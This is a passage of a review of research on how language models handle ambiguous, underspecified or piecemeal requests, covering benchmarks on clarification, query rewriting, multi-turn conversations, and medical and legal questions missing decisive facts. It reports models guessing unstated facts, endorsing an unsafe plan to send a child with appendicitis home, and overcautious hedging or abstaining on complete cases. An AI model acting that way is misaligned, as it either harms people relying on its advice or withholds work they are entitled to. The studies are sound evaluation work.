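Su and Cardie asked ten models to answer 1,000 of these questions and, separately, to judge whether each one was ambiguous, so that they could compare how the models respond with what they can recognise. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows results for five of the models. "Passages" are retrieved Wikipedia texts about the question.

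| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions, no passages | Asked about ambiguous questions, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

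GPT-4o judged four in five ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, yet it asked the user about one in 200. The paper's title, *Knowing but Not Showing*, describes this gap, but the second column suggests the models knew less than the first column implies, because GPT-4o also flagged most of the clear questions as ambiguous. The average of each model's accuracy on ambiguous questions and its accuracy on clear ones was between 51% and 62% for the ten models without passages, where a coin toss would score 50%. GPT-4o even flagged 65% of the specific questions that people had written to remove the ambiguity.

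The judging prompt may have caused some of the apparent false alarms, since it defined a question as ambiguous if it could refer to different entities, periods or contexts, which is true of many questions. The labels are not fully reliable either. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, chose not to use most of this data set because its annotators had applied inconsistent standards. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be reasonable judgements. Signals inside a model might also separate clear from ambiguous questions better than its stated judgement does.

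A chatbot that acted on these judgements would ask for clarification too often. If GPT-4.1 asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would ask about 434 ambiguous questions and 220 clear ones out of the 1,000 in the test, so a third of its requests would be unnecessary. It would also still miss 141 ambiguous questions.

Retrieved passages improved the average accuracy of the judgements for nine of the ten models, mostly because the models flagged fewer clear questions as ambiguous. But passages also made the models ask for clarification less often when answering. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question is answerable, without checking whether the passage supports more than one reading. Some of this reduction was an improvement for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without passages, it asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions, slightly more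 than its rate for ambiguous ones, and with passages that fell to 0.5%.

These rates come from GPT-5-nano, a small model used as a judge, and its labels are sometimes inconsistent. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions without passages, it recorded no refusals and almost no clarifying questions, yet it labeled only 91.7% of the replies as answers containing neither. Clarifying questions were so rare that errors of this size would not change the main finding.

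The models in Sadi and colleagues' experiment asked for clarification far more often, in about a third of cases. They are newer, but the difference in the questions probably matters too, because a model can detect that "this chief" doesn't identify anyone without knowing anything about chiefs. The two studies used different models and different questions, so comparing them does not show how much each difference contributes.

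Asking the user to clarify is of limited value here too, because the model often answers even the specific question incorrectly. GPT-4.1, given the specific versions of the ambiguous questions without passages, answered 55.0% of them correctly. It answered every specific version correctly for only 21.4% of the ambiguous questions.

### Evidence from 369,837 questions

Removing the subject by hand produces some odd questions that few people would type. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) at the bank JPMorgan instead analysed 369,837 questions that they had not made vague themselves, looking for a link between vagueness and errors. The questions come from 13 question-answering test sets, not from records of people using a chatbot, although the paper calls them real-world queries.

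A 2024 version of GPT-4o answered six paraphrases of each question, and a formula, which relied mainly on a model judge, marked each answer right or wrong. The team classed a question as "safe" if all six answers were right, "borderline" if one to three were wrong and "risky" if four or more were wrong. GPT-4o also tagged the questions for features such as negation, rare words and lack of specificity. A question lacked specificity if, for example, it left out a needed time, place or name, or had several plausible readings.

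GPT-4o tagged about 18% of the questions as lacking specificity. Of the features linked to more errors, this one had the strongest link. Questions that lacked specificity had 2.4 times the odds of falling into a riskier class, compared with 1.8 times for complicated sentence structure and 1.1 times for words with several meanings. When the team compared questions that were similar in their other features, test set and format, those lacking specificity were still about 20 percentage points more likely to be risky.

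This does not prove that vagueness caused the errors. The comparison can adjust only for things the team recorded. If people tend to write vaguer questions about obscure subjects, the obscurity could explain some of the errors. GPT-4o both tagged and answered the questions, so it may have tagged some as vague partly because it had little information about the subject. Each answer also had to match the test set's, so a sensible answer to a different reading of the question would count as wrong. Watson and colleagues describe their results as associations, found in English and with one class of model. The paired experiment is better evidence of cause, although it covers 142 questions and this study covers hundreds of thousands.

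Based on their results, they advise users to name the time, place or person, state what the answer is for (such as comparing, summarising or verifying), and explain any word with two meanings. They did not test whether following this advice reduces errors.

### Rewriting the question before answering it

Few users will follow such advice, so some researchers have a program rewrite the question before the model answers. Huang and colleagues measured how much this rewriting could help at best. They first had a small model, Qwen3-4B, sort 3,824 questions from four test sets into complete and underspecified. It classed 15.9% of the TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of the FRAMES questions as underspecified. These shares are rough, because Qwen3-4B was right only 71% to 77% of the time on questions with known labels.

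GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the underspecified questions, and each model answered the versions that the other had written. The score measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. GPT-4o's score rose on all four sets, by 8 to 20 percentage points. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. Gemini gained 9 to 11 points on three sets and lost 1.6 points on TriviaQA, where most questions already include the details needed to answer them.

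Rewriting would probably help a working chatbot less, because the rewriting model in this test had seen the correct answer. Asked the question in the paper's title, "Who is the richest club in the championship?", GPT-4o named Leicester City, while the test set's answer is Manchester City. GPT-4o's answer arguably fits the wording better, because the Championship is the second division of English football, in which Leicester has played, and Manchester City plays in the division above. A model that had not seen the expected answer would have no reason to rewrite the question to fit Manchester City.

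Because the rewriting model has the answer, it can also include clues in the rewritten questions. The team checked that these questions shared few words with the answers, but a clue can use different words. They acknowledge that some of the questions may have become too easy.

Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *No One Size Fits All*, tested rewriting questions without access to the answers. GPT-4o rewrote the questions by paraphrasing them, simplifying them, resolving vague references, defining technical terms or adding detail. With no rewriting, GPT-4o answered an average of 68.1% of the questions correctly across 16 test set-ups. Paraphrasing and simplifying made practically no difference, at 68.2% each. Accuracy fell to 66.1% with vague references resolved, 65.8% with terms defined and 61.9% with detail added.

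Resolving references and adding detail, the two rewrites that sound most useful for incomplete questions, were among the harmful ones. This is probably because the rewriting model had only the question to work from. The model has to invent any detail the question leaves out, and an instruction to add detail encourages the most invention.

The team's own system, QueryBandits, chooses a rewrite separately for each question. By trying different rewrites and scoring the answers, it learns which kind suits questions with which features. Its best version reached 76.6%, 8.5 points higher than without rewriting. In one example, a question about counting integers left the lower limit unclear, and GPT-4o counted eight. QueryBandits chose a rewrite that spelled out the limits, and the model then gave the expected answer, nine.

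Rewriting will probably help less in practice. The system learns by comparing answers with known correct ones, which a chatbot in use does not have. The team also chose questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in their original wording but got wrong in one to three of five paraphrases. Rewriting has the best chance of helping with these questions, because the model can answer them and the wording determines whether it does. Rewriting the original wordings rarely improved accuracy, which the team attributes to the model having memorised well-known tests.

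It is also hard to explain why a simpler learning method that ignored the question's features reached 75.6%, far above every fixed rewrite. Such a method can only favour whichever rewrite works best overall, so it should do about as well as the best fixed one. This leaves some doubt about how much of the gain comes from matching the rewrite to the question.

When a question lacks a subject, the main danger is that the rewriting program fills in the wrong one. It might turn "Of which tribe was this chief?" into a question about Sitting Bull. The answering model would receive a complete question and could correctly reply that he was Lakota. Nothing in the question would prompt it to hedge, and checking the answer against sources would reveal no error. A user who meant Geronimo would still have the wrong answer, and the guess would be harder to find because it happened before the model started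 to answer.

The user could catch the mistake if the chatbot displayed the rewritten question or named Sitting Bull in its answer. Watson and colleagues suggest that a program that detects vague questions could also send the riskiest ones to a clarifying step or to retrieval. Web retrieval is unlikely to help when the subject is missing, because no web page records which chief the user meant, though an earlier message in the conversation might.

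## Instructions that arrive over several messages

A detail given in an earlier message helps only if the model uses it when it answers. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by giving 15 models the same instructions, either complete in one message or in pieces over several. By the last message the model had the same information either way, yet average performance was about 90% with complete instructions and 65% with instructions in pieces, according to the paper's introduction.

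### A snowball problem in five pieces

In one of the test problems, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

When the problem is split across several messages, the first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. The next four add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 in total, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The following example illustrates the mistakes the paper describes and is not a transcript.

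The first message contains no numbers, so a good reply would be a request for them, while a hasty one would be based on an assumed rate and target. The second message adds nothing to the calculation. The third gives a rate but no target, and the model might assume that 40 snowballs are enough and answer 2 hours. After the fourth, the model can divide 60 by 20 and answer 3 hours, which is reasonable because nothing so far suggests that the snowballs melt.

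The fifth message makes the earlier answer of 3 hours wrong, so the model should redo the whole calculation. If it builds on that answer, it may simply repeat it, or it may add the time needed to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in 3 hours. At 20 snowballs an hour, that adds 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2, but this ignores the snowballs that melt during the extra time. The model could give either wrong answer with neat working and no sign of doubt.

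More caution would prevent the guess of 2 hours, but it would not help after the fourth message, when the problem looks complete. A model therefore also has to be able to abandon an answer that was sensible at the time.

### How the experiment worked

Laban and colleagues used 600 instructions for six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries, commands to other software, solutions to school mathematics problems, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents each. GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the full instruction and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The team checked 200 conversations by hand and judged about 98% of them valid.

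Splitting an instruction into pieces also changes its wording, and that alone might make it harder to follow. To control for this, the team put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. The table shows the average of the 15 models' published scores on the four tasks where an answer is either right or wrong.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
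|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72% | 66% | 51% |
| Database queries | 88% | 81% | 36% |
| Software commands | 90% | 89% | 51% |
| Mathematics | 87% | 86% | 60% |

Average performance on these four tasks fell from 84% to 49%, a steeper drop than the one given in the introduction. Across all six tasks, the models lost an average of 39% of their score. In the control they kept 95.1% of their score, so the new wording explains little of the loss.

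The scoring even favoured the longer conversations, because it counted the best answer in each one, so a model that received five messages had up to five attempts (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, in the version of the paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR). They describe the experiment as a stress test, not a measurement of ordinary conversations. Real users may give up, change their minds or never supply the last detail.

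In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages caused a large drop in performance. The test used only 31 instructions, all fairly complex, so splitting simpler requests in two may do less harm. Translation quality showed no clear drop when the user sent a document two sentences at a time. A model can translate each new pair without changing what it has already written, whereas learning that snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

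### Aptitude and unreliability

An average of 60% could mean that a model always solves the same six problems out of ten, or that it solves every problem six times out of ten. To distinguish these cases, Laban and colleagues took the ten scores for each instruction, on a scale from 0 to 100, and defined

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores,

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

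Aptitude is roughly the model's score in its good conversations, and unreliability is the gap between its scores in good and bad ones. If a model always solves a problem, its aptitude on that problem is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it succeeds in six conversations out of ten, both measures are 100. The team averaged each measure over all instructions.

Giving the instruction in pieces lowered aptitude by 16% on average and more than doubled unreliability. Gemini 2.5 Pro could still often solve the problems, but much less consistently. Its aptitude fell from 83 to 71, while its 10th-percentile score fell from 70 to 20.

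Random variation in the wording of replies contributes to this. Developers can reduce it with a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was only 2.8 points with the original instruction but still about 30 when the pieces were spread over several messages. Small differences remain even then, and one in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

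In the coding and mathematics conversations, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and harder problems may also invite early answers. However, correct programs were also 27% longer when the instruction came in pieces, which the researchers attribute to code left over from earlier assumptions.

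### Restating the information

Repeating the details should help if the models have merely lost track of them. Laban and colleagues tested this on the four right-or-wrong tasks by having the user either repeat all the earlier pieces in each new message or add a recap of everything at the end.

| Format | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
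| Pieces over several messages | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Same, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| Same, with a recap at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

Repeating the pieces each time recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. The final recap recovered 44% and 52%, but a chatbot operator could not easily automate it because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Warning the model in its standing instructions that the user might reveal details over several messages raised performance by only about 1%.

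GPT-4o scored 76.6% with the recap and 90.9% in the control, which gave it the list alone. The recap contained the same list and came on top of several earlier attempts, so the conversation before it must have done some harm. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation is going badly to ask the chatbot to consolidate everything they have told it, and to paste the result into a new conversation. A user should read the result first, since the chatbot might include its own assumptions among the facts.

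Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly, in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it. They took finished conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and three older or smaller models, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but caused 195 of the 1,329 original successes to fail.

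Because some answers would have changed on any second attempt, Li and colleagues compared removing the model's earlier replies with a plain retry on 40 conversations in which the small model Qwen3-14B had done badly. Removing the replies gave much better results. Over the full set, however, the average gain was only 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. Removal helped most with software commands and made programming results worse, perhaps because a half-finished program is useful to have. The remedy therefore needs to be more selective than deleting everything the model has written.

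### Unreliable models or misunderstood users

Laban and colleagues blame the models, which answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own earlier answers. They want developers to make models as reliable over several messages as they are with one. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, disagree. They consider an early provisional answer a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasion. They think the main problem is that models misinterpret what a user means because they fall back on what an average user would want.

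They argue that the simulated users widened this gap by never objecting. Suppose the chatbot answers 3 hours and the user replies only that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes. A person might take the reply as a correction, but a model may take it to mean that the user accepts the answer so far.

Liu and colleagues express the argument as a formula for the probability of a reply *R* given a conversation *C*, summed over everything the user might intend, *I*:

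P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*).

One account of model performance distinguishes the ability to do a task once the intention is clear from the ability to infer the intention from the conversation. On this account, the first ability stays about the same when an instruction comes in pieces, but the second gets worse.

Their remedy gives the second job to a separate model, the mediator. It reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, and the answering model works from that request. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model draws up by comparing failed conversations with complete instructions that worked. In tests on the same four tasks, the average scores were:

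| Model | Original instruction | Pieces over several messages | Pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss for each model. A plain summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 54.7%, and a memory system that stores facts about the user raised it to 56.5%. Forgotten facts therefore seem to be a small part of the problem.

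These results do not settle the dispute in favour of Liu and colleagues. Under one of their published rules, the mediator takes facts only from the user and ignores the chatbot's replies. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing the chatbot's earlier guesses, which Laban and colleagues identified as the fault. The mediator is also meant to learn an individual user's habits, but the simulated users all behaved in much the same way, so the experiment could not test that part of the theory.

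Liu and colleagues did not test users who object, either. The closest evidence is the final recap in the original experiment, which also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong. That recap recovered only about half of the loss, so the users' silence probably does not explain all of it.

Their boldest claim is that larger models and better training cannot close the gap, because the user's words leave out information the model needs. This is true midway through a conversation, but by the end of these tests the user has supplied all of that information, and the mediator's success shows that a model can put it together from the transcript.

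### Training a model on its own better answers

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) showed that training can close most of the gap between how well small models do when instructions arrive over several messages and when they arrive all at once. The method relies on the model already doing well when it gets everything at once.

In the first stage, the model trains on example conversations in which the chatbot says it needs more information, or asks for a particular detail, until the last piece of the instructions arrives. The second stage uses two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, receives all the pieces in a single message, while the other, the student, receives them one at a time and writes its own replies between them. At each token of the final answer, the training program compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token and adjusts the student to bring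 them closer. This trains the student to answer after a long conversation as it would if it had received the complete question at once.

The team tested five open models on the mathematics problems from the original experiment, after training them on different problems of the same type.

| Model | All pieces in one message, before training | Several messages, before training | Several messages, after training |
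|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

After training, the models reached between 92% and 100% of their original single-message accuracy. The smallest model lost 7.6 points when it received all the pieces at once, while the others stayed within 4.4 points of their earlier scores.

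The first stage alone raised Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to only 55.6%. Models given only this stage tended to defer too much and might still ask for information after the user had supplied everything. Chen, Wu and Leskovec do not report how often this happened. After both stages, the five models had still not attempted an answer by the time they had all the information in 0.9% to 3.3% of conversations, compared with 5.0% to 22.2% before either stage.

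Telling a model to wait was much less dependable. An instruction not to calculate anything until the user had given every number raised Phi-4's score from 61.2% to 67.9% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 44.7% to 31.3%. Using a second model to decide when there was enough information lowered the scores of all five models.

The training also carried over to database queries and software commands after a short extra round of training on examples of each. Phi-4's score on database queries rose from 38.5% to 82.2%. In a small test, Llama 3.1 8B was 69.5% accurate when the simulated user first gave wrong numbers and later corrected them, compared with 71.0% when the numbers were right from the start. All of this work used cooperative simulated users who eventually supplied everything needed. With real users, a model must also judge whether a missing detail matters enough to ask about.

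### Newer models and changes of mind

Models from 2026 still have the problem. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in September on 414 instructions adapted from the original experiment. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% when an instruction arrived in one message to 55.4% when it arrived over several. The table shows three of the newer models, none from the later GPT-6 generation.

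| Model | Python functions | Mathematics | Database queries | Software commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% → 93% | 95% → 77% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% → 88% | 95% → 65% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% → 95% | 98% → 56% | 93% → 36% | 94% → 38% |

These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because this study scored only the final reply, not the best one. Even so, programming differed sharply from the other tasks. The researchers suggest that recent work on coding assistants may have made models better at programming over several messages, without helping as much with other tasks.

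*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models in eight-message programming conversations in which the user kept changing what the program should do. In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, the program lost behaviour that had been correct earlier.

Chen, Chen and colleagues also had the simulated user suggest a change and then reject it. In one example, a customer who is buying four bags considers buying two, then decides to stay with four. The rejected change doesn't affect the correct answer, but average accuracy fell from 55.4% to 47.4%. Accuracy also fell when the user accepted the change (to 49.9%) and after two harmless clarifications (to 51.0%).

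In 60% of the new errors after a rejection, the reply included the rejected detail. Rejected suggestions also lowered accuracy, from 91.7% to 84.2%, when the whole exchange was in a single message. This fits poorly with the view that silent users are the main cause, because the user states the decision. But the users were rejecting their own suggestions, not the chatbot's assumptions, so the test does not show how well models respond to an objection.

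The team then trained four small models with a version of the teacher-and-student method in which the teacher sees only the requirements that still apply. Average accuracy across the different conversation types rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. This improvement was smaller than the one *Found in Conversation* reported, but the mix of conversations was harder.

Retrieval does not remove the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that some systems did worse as soon as a question came as conversational clues, while others fetched the right evidence but failed to use it. However, at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance, and with some retrieval methods, consolidating the conversation eliminated the gap.

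## Medical and legal questions with a decisive fact missing, and training models to ask

In medicine, premature closure means settling on a diagnosis or treatment before gathering enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, looked for the same fault in five language models. They first took 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa, and deleted the correct option from half the questions in each set. The models were allowed to abstain, so choosing any remaining option on those questions was an error. The table shows how often the models made this error, with ordinary instructions and then with an added safety instruction.

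| Model | MedQA | MedQA, safety instruction | AfriMed-QA | AfriMed-QA, safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |

The safety instruction required a model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. It ended with "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." The instruction cut these errors from about 70% to 48% on average. Grok 3 improved most but also lost accuracy on the questions that still had a right answer. For the other four models, the errors fell by about 18 percentage points, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by an average of 1 point.

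That is a good trade-off in a test where half the questions have no right answer. If only one question in 20 had no right answer, the instruction would lose about as many correct answers as it prevented errors, though in medicine an error usually does more harm than an abstention.

Unlike the dog owner's question about prednisone, these exam questions include all the patient's details and leave out only the right option. HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, is a closer match. It includes 181 low-risk questions that physicians had tagged as lacking context. With ordinary instructions, the models answered between 73.2% (GPT-5.4) and 96.1% (DeepSeek R1) of these without seeking clarification. On another 180 questions that lacked context but might be urgent, the failure rate was only 5.0% to 35.8%.

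Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to explicit signs of danger but not to missing context. However, the two rates count different kinds of failure. A reply to a low-risk question failed if it didn't ask for clarification, while a reply to an urgent question failed if it gave advice without directing the patient to suitable care. A model could therefore pass the urgent questions by sending every patient to hospital, without detecting that any information was missing.

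The low-risk figures may also be somewhat harsh. The ordinary instructions were to give a "clear, direct, and clinically appropriate" response, and a reply that gave general advice and stated its assumptions would probably still have counted as a failure. GPT-5.4 was also the main judge, so its own low rate calls for some caution, although a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, largely agreed with its labels.

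For these conversations, the safety instruction was to express uncertainty when information was missing. It reduced premature closure by 4 to 8 points across the study's 861 HealthBench questions. The models were no more hesitant on complete questions, asking for clarification or recommending urgent care in 3.5% of cases with either set of instructions.

The study also included 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. The models gave confident guidance on 78% of them on average, and even with the safety instruction, each did so on more than half. But some of these failures have little to do with missing information. In one, the user describes a five-year-old with textbook signs of appendicitis and requests notes for sending the child home with antibiotics. The prompt included all the symptoms, but Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan instead of objecting.

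### Facts that reverse legal advice

Legal advice can depend on a fact missing from the question. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on an AI model for legal and other professional work, describes a test question about a goat that injured two farmhands. The question omits which US state's law applies and who owns the goat. A model gets credit for naming these missing facts, asking about them or making its answer depend on them.

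Who owns the goat matters because employees in the United States who are hurt at work usually claim workers' compensation and cannot sue their employer. Advice to sue would usually be wrong if the farmhands' employer owns the goat, but suing may be their best option if a neighbour owns it. The state matters too, partly because some states exempt certain farms from workers' compensation.

The question belongs to *InsufficiencyBench* (2026), a set of 202 questions covering six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions. It consists of 58 original questions and 144 versions with important facts left out, all annotated by practising attorneys. The main score combines recall, the share of the missing facts that a model identifies, with precision, the share of the gaps it reports that are real:

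F₂ = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

The score weights recall more heavily than precision, because missing a decisive fact is worse than asking for one too many. A model that found half the missing facts with no false alarms would score 0.56, while one that found them all but raised an equal number of false alarms would score 0.83. None of the ten leading models tested scored above 0.46, and their median recall was 0.44. Models either hedged whether or not a fact was missing, or made up the missing facts without saying so. No model both flagged the gaps in incomplete questions and answered the complete ones directly.

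Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, found a similar choice between faults in claims for unemployment benefit. They worked with Colorado's labor department, which gave them access to the guidance it uses to train staff. In one of their cases, an employer cuts a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour and the worker quits within a week. Under the guidance, the worker may qualify for benefit, but the cut must have been unreasonable, and the worker must have objected to it and not accepted the new terms. The description of the case doesn't say whether the worker objected or accepted the lower rate before leaving, so it's unclear whether they would pass this test.

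The team wrote 250 questions and withheld critical facts from 56% of them. Every system received the relevant law and guidance through retrieval. The correct answer to an incomplete case was "inconclusive". The table shows how often three of the systems were right, with a standard prompt and with a stricter one that told them not to assume unstated facts.

| System | Complete cases, standard prompt | Incomplete cases, standard prompt | Complete cases, stricter prompt | Incomplete cases, stricter prompt |
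|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |

With the standard prompt, these three and Google's NotebookLM averaged only 15% accuracy on the incomplete cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected the claim in 68% of them, although none contained a fact that would disqualify the worker. The stricter prompt tripled GPT-5.2's score on incomplete cases but made it worse at deciding complete ones. In a benefits office, that would delay payments to people whose claims were ready to approve.

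To avoid this trade-off, Afane and colleagues built SPEC, a system that must look for gaps before deciding anything. It first retrieves the relevant passages of law and guidance. One copy of the model turns them into a checklist of requirements. Another compares each requirement with the facts of the case, and either quotes the passage that satisfies it or marks it as unaddressed. A third reviews this work, can overrule it, and judges whether each gap could change the outcome. If a critical gap remains, SPEC reports the case as inconclusive and lists the facts still needed.

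Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, SPEC was correct on about 89% of complete cases and about 89% of incomplete ones. When a single copy of the model did all three jobs, it was correct on 83% of complete cases and 75% of incomplete ones, so the separate review seems to matter. However, SPEC costs more to run, and the team created all the incomplete test cases by deleting facts. In real claims, the worker and the employer may also give conflicting accounts.

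As the paper suggests, SPEC's advantage over the standard prompts would be larger in practice, because Colorado's staff sought more information in 87% of real claims. But its advantage over GPT-5.2 with the stricter prompt would shrink. If 87% of cases were incomplete, GPT-5.2 with that prompt would get about 87% right overall, 2 points behind SPEC, compared with 9 points behind in the test. An office with mostly incomplete claims might therefore do nearly as well with a cautious prompt, though the few claimants with complete cases would be worse served.

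### When a question is worth asking

A chatbot that asked about every gap would be tiresome, so it needs some way to decide which gaps matter. A simple rule is to ask when

probability of a wrong assumption × cost of the error > cost of the question.

Suppose a wrong assumption would waste 10 minutes of the user's time and answering a question would take 1 minute. If the assumption has a 30% chance of being wrong, guessing wastes 3 minutes on average, so the chatbot should ask. If the chance is 5%, guessing wastes half a minute on average, so the chatbot should answer and state its assumption. The break-even point is 10%. For the dog owner, a wrong dose could do serious harm and typing the dog's weight takes seconds, so the chatbot should ask even if the chance of error is very small.

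If stating the assumption lets the user spot the mistake and get a corrected answer in 2 minutes instead of 10, the break-even point rises to 50%, so answering first is quicker even at a 30% chance of error. This works only if the user reads the assumption before acting on the answer.

The rule also works only if the model can estimate the probability reasonably well, and models that recognise ambiguity only crudely will often get this wrong. The model must also be able to find the right question. In *QuestBench*, a set of problems that each lack one piece of information, models had to pick the most useful question from a list. They did well on school mathematics but were right only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Models that could solve the complete version of a problem could still pick the wrong question.

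*DLawBench* (2026) found a related weakness in simulated legal consultations, where a model talks to a client over several messages and then writes a memo. GLM-5.1 included 76.6% of the relevant facts in its memos but scored only 36.0% for asking follow-up or verification questions and 33.1% for resolving the legal issues. A memo that repeats most of what the client said can look thorough but still lack the fact that decides the case.

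### How AskBench trains a model to ask

Developers can reward a model for asking, rather than give it a rule. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces a test called AskBench and a training method that uses such rewards. The method teaches models to request missing information, unlike the training described earlier for gradually revealed instructions, which taught them to wait for it.

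The process starts with an ordinary question and its answer. In one example, the question is what an electrocardiogram (ECG) indicates for a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain. A language model shortens this to "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" It also lists the details it removed, including the patient's age, his medical history, the sudden onset of the pain and the ECG details, and these become checkpoints.

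The model in training then exchanges messages with a larger model that acts as both judge and simulated user. The larger model first classifies each reply as a question or a final answer. If the reply is a question, it reveals only what was asked for; otherwise, it grades the answer against the original question and answer. In the main test, a conversation has at most three turns, and the last must be an answer.

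During training, the judge also scores each step:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives a final answer too early | −2.0 |
| Asks a question that targets no checkpoint | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the checkpoints | 0.8 |
| Asks about all the checkpoints | 1.0 |
| Answers correctly on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Answers wrongly on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

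A training algorithm then adjusts the model so that conversations with higher rewards become more likely. An early guess lowers the reward more than a wrong answer at the end does, which removes the incentive to guess that a model has when a test counts only correct answers. The team had also tried training on examples of good conversations, but this hurt the model's performance on health questions unlike those in the training data.

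Zhao and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, one on questions with missing information and the other on questions containing false claims. The table compares both copies with two much larger models from 2025 on 400 questions with missing information. A question asked by a model counts as needless here if the model already had every missing fact.

| Model | Correct final answers | Obtained every missing fact | Asked a needless question |
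|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Trained on missing information | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| Trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0.0% |

Training nearly doubled the small model's accuracy and put it ahead of both larger models. It helped less with false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 84.0% of those questions correctly without special training, while the copy of the small model trained on false claims answered only 54.8% correctly and asked needless questions in 46.3% of conversations. The copy trained on missing information was more accurate, at 62.8%, which suggests that correcting a false premise also takes knowledge that a small model may lack.

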